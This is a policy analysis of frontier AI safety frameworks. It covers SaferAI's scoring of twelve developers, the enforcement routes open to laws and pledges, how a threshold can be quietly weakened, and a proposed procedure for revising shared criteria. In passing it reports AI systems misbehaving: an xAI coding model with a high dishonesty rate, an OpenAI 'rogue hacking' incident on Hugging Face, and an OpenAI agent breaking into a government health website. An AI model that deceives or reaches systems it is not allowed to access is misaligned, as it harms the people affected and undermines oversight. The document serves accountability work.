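Outsiders can check a company's written promises without special access. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, scored twelve companies on 65 criteria taken from the practices of industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave each company 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. A firm promise earned more than a statement that the company "may" do something.

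The researchers gave some criteria more weight than others and averaged the marks within each of four areas, which count equally towards the total. They also combined the highest mark any company had received on each criterion to see how a company that made all the best existing promises would score.

| Area | Median company | Best company | Best marks combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
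| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

The study's main table of results gives the combined total as 51%, not 54%, because it uses a score of 28% for analysing and evaluating risks. But 28% is only OpenAI's score in that area. Combining the best scores from all twelve companies should normally give a higher figure, so 54% is probably correct.

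The gap between 18% and 54% means most companies could improve their frameworks a lot by copying promises that others have already published. The gap is widest in governance, where companies can borrow from banks and other established industries. Even the combined score is far from 100%, partly because nobody yet has good methods for measuring some of the risks.

The scores for outside checking are particularly relevant to a shared criterion. G42, a developer from the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% for promising annual external audits. Anthropic scored 75% for roughly annual reviews, which covered whether it had followed its procedures but not whether its conclusions were right. All twelve companies scored 0% on promising to let outside evaluators report independently and without suppression. The agreements with METR and Apollo go further, but they are separate from the frameworks that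 the researchers scored.

A high score doesn't show that a company keeps its promises. The researchers point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card despite having committed to share evaluation results. A company that does more than it writes down could also receive a low score. The scores don't measure the quality of the promises either, since a company can earn credit for a clear threshold that is much too high to catch a dangerous model.

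Some marks also depend on judgement, and SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. The researchers disclosed their involvement with G42 and published their reasons for all 780 marks, so readers can check them. Several companies have since replaced their frameworks, so a drafting group should use the method to compare current promises rather than rely on the old rankings.

### When a company misses a criterion

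A failed check has little effect if the company can carry on as before. When xAI released a coding model with a dishonesty rate far above the company's own limit, for example, its framework set no consequence for the breach. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour by themselves. She also wants measurement standards, ways to report failed checks, compulsory repairs and clear responsibilities.

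A criterion can specify some consequences itself. It could require the developer to tell the evaluator and the standards body within a few days, block the next step until safeguards are in place, and let the evaluator decide whether a repeat test is needed. But a company can leave a voluntary body, so stronger consequences usually have to come from law.

| Instrument | What it asks of developers | Consequence of a breach | Status in early December 2026 |
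|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Fine of up to USD 1 million per violation | In force |
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher | In force |
| Australia's planned law | Meet six safety duties | "Significant penalties", with no amount given | Announced, with no draft law |
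| White House Accord | Adopt internal controls and hire outside auditors | None in law | Signed by six companies |
| Paris call | Allow some independent testing and give early warnings | Unclear | Signed by ten companies and open to others |

SB 53 mostly requires a company to keep its own commitments. Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* describes it as the first American law to regulate frontier developers. A shared criterion would gain legal force in California once a company copied it into its framework. However, the law gives companies a reason to make few, vague commitments, because these are harder to violate. What counts as a violation also remains unclear. The maximum fine is small as well, at USD 1 million, which a company with USD 50 billion in annual revenue earns in under 11 minutes.

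The EU AI Act sets duties that apply whatever a company has promised. Signing the Code of Practice is one way to show compliance, and signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the Code's requirements. A developer therefore can't escape its duties by writing a weaker framework, but officials have to judge whether the framework is good enough. Illinois SB 315 requires outside audits, which SB 53 does not. Audits would help establish whether a company kept to a criterion, if the criterion is clear enough to audit.

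California has also shown that a state can act under older laws. On 16 November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking its Unfair Competition Law, and that Bonta called the attack one of 80 known incidents. The state wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from them. Bonk (2026), in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, reports that it is also seeking USD 2,500 per violation.

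If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total only USD 200,000, so the order to change practices could matter far more. OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem every major developer has found. The court has not yet ruled. Bonta also argues that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive, so companies' public statements about a shared criterion might be used against them in court even where no AI law applies.

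Pledges are quicker to agree than laws but harder to enforce. In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, so the pledge may already have had some effect. Six governments, including France and Canada, back the November Paris call, as do companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. Its signatories agreed to follow common technical standards and to shut systems down when things go wrong. But BetaKit, a Canadian technology publication, notes that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments have not signed.

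Australia announced its plan on 10 November, along with the recommendations of a review into how an OpenAI agent got into a government health website. Developers would have to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish safety frameworks, and respond to updated standards. A new regulator would enforce these duties. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the government has given no start date and has not said which companies or models the law would cover. A shared criterion could help fill in details such as what counts as a serious risk.

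Australia has not settled whether the government could use a company's own incident reports against it. A parliamentary committee recommended limits on this to encourage early reporting, and the government has agreed to explore them. Any criterion with penalties raises the same problem, because a company that faces a large fine for every failed test has a reason to test less, unless somebody else runs the tests. It would be sensible to punish concealment much more heavily than a failure that the developer reports promptly.

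### How a threshold can weaken unnoticed

Rewriting a criterion can weaken it, even if it is enforceable. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework set the threshold for AI research at a model that substantially accelerated progress, "e.g. 2x" compared with the rates of 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0 kept "substantially" but dropped the example and compared progress with "historical rates". Readers would have had to compare the two published versions to notice the change, and *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found no clear justification for it.

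The effect could be large. Suppose progress ran at a steady rate of 1 from 2020 to 2024, rose to 1.8 in 2025 and 2026, and then reached 2.2. Against the old baseline, the ratio is 2.2, which exceeds the example of 2. If the company takes "historical rates" to mean the average from 2020 to 2026, the baseline becomes

(5 × 1 + 2 × 1.8) / 7 ≈ 1.23

and the ratio falls to 2.2 / 1.23, or about 1.8. Nothing about the models has changed, but the company could now reasonably decide that they are below the threshold.

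In the same revision, Google DeepMind also replaced two cyber thresholds, which had included numerical benchmarks, with a single, less precise one. It had previously promised to update its safety arguments, but now wrote that they "may be updated if deemed necessary". The company might have kept stricter rules internally, or learned that its original benchmarks were poor.

Companies can also change their criteria suspiciously close to a release. xAI's draft framework included specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded those for cyber abilities. In August xAI published the final framework without them. The timing doesn't prove that xAI removed the thresholds because of Grok 4, but a good revision procedure would have required it to explain the decision. Anthropic did better in this respect when it published extensive reasons for its controversial decision to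 drop its pledge to pause.

### A procedure for revising a shared criterion

A drafting group needs a fixed schedule for reviewing each criterion, perhaps every six months, so that nobody has to persuade the group to hold a review. Some events should trigger an earlier review, including a serious incident, a saturated test, two competent teams reaching different verdicts on the same model, and new evidence about how much harm an ability causes. Any member or evaluator should be able to ask for an early review, and the group should publish its reasons if it refuses.

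Tightening a threshold should be easier than loosening it, because an unnecessary safeguard costs money and delays useful products, while a missing one might contribute to a disaster. The group could let a simple majority tighten a threshold immediately after an incident, with the change expiring after three months unless members confirm it. Loosening a threshold could require a larger majority that includes most of the members who don't work for developers.

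A company whose unreleased model is close to the threshold should not vote on loosening it. If every developer in the group is in this position, the independent members should decide alone after hearing from all of them. A looser threshold should also not apply to a model that testers have already begun to assess, because a company could otherwise fail a test and then ask for a looser threshold.

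A fair objection to this procedure is that companies will resist strict thresholds if they can never get rid of bad ones. Anthropic, for example, would have gained little by permanently keeping a biology threshold that, read literally, many models already met. The procedure should therefore allow loosening when there is good evidence for it, such as a trial showing that an ability matters less than the group thought, but not just because the old threshold has become inconvenient.

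When the group replaces a test, testers should run the old and new versions on the same models, with the same elicitation, before it retires the old one. Here is an invented example in which the old threshold was a score of 50%:

| Model | Old test | Verdict | New test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38% | Below the threshold | 12% |
| B | 49% | Below | 21% |
| C | 56% | Above | 30% |
| D | 71% | Above | 44% |

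Any new threshold above 21% and no higher than 30% would leave the verdict on each of the four models unchanged. The group can't tell where in that range the old threshold lies, so 22% would be a cautious choice. If it chose 35%, model C would no longer need safeguards. That would loosen the criterion, even if the group called it a technical update, so the group should follow the stricter voting rule.

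Four models are a small sample, and the two tests may measure somewhat different abilities. If the new test ranks the models differently, there may be no threshold that reproduces all the old verdicts, and the group has to decide which test better reflects the harm. It should make that decision separately from how much risk to accept. The group also needs to plan the comparison early, because an old test that all current models pass gives little information about the threshold, and developers withdraw their older models. Evaluators should keep access to a few older models.

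The group should publish every change before it takes effect, with the old and new wording side by side. The notice should give the reason, the evidence, who asked for the change, and any objections from members. It should also list the models whose verdicts would differ under the new text, leaving out the names of unreleased ones if necessary. Such a notice for Google DeepMind's revision would have shown that the company had removed the example of a doubling, and whether any model that met the old threshold fell below the new one.
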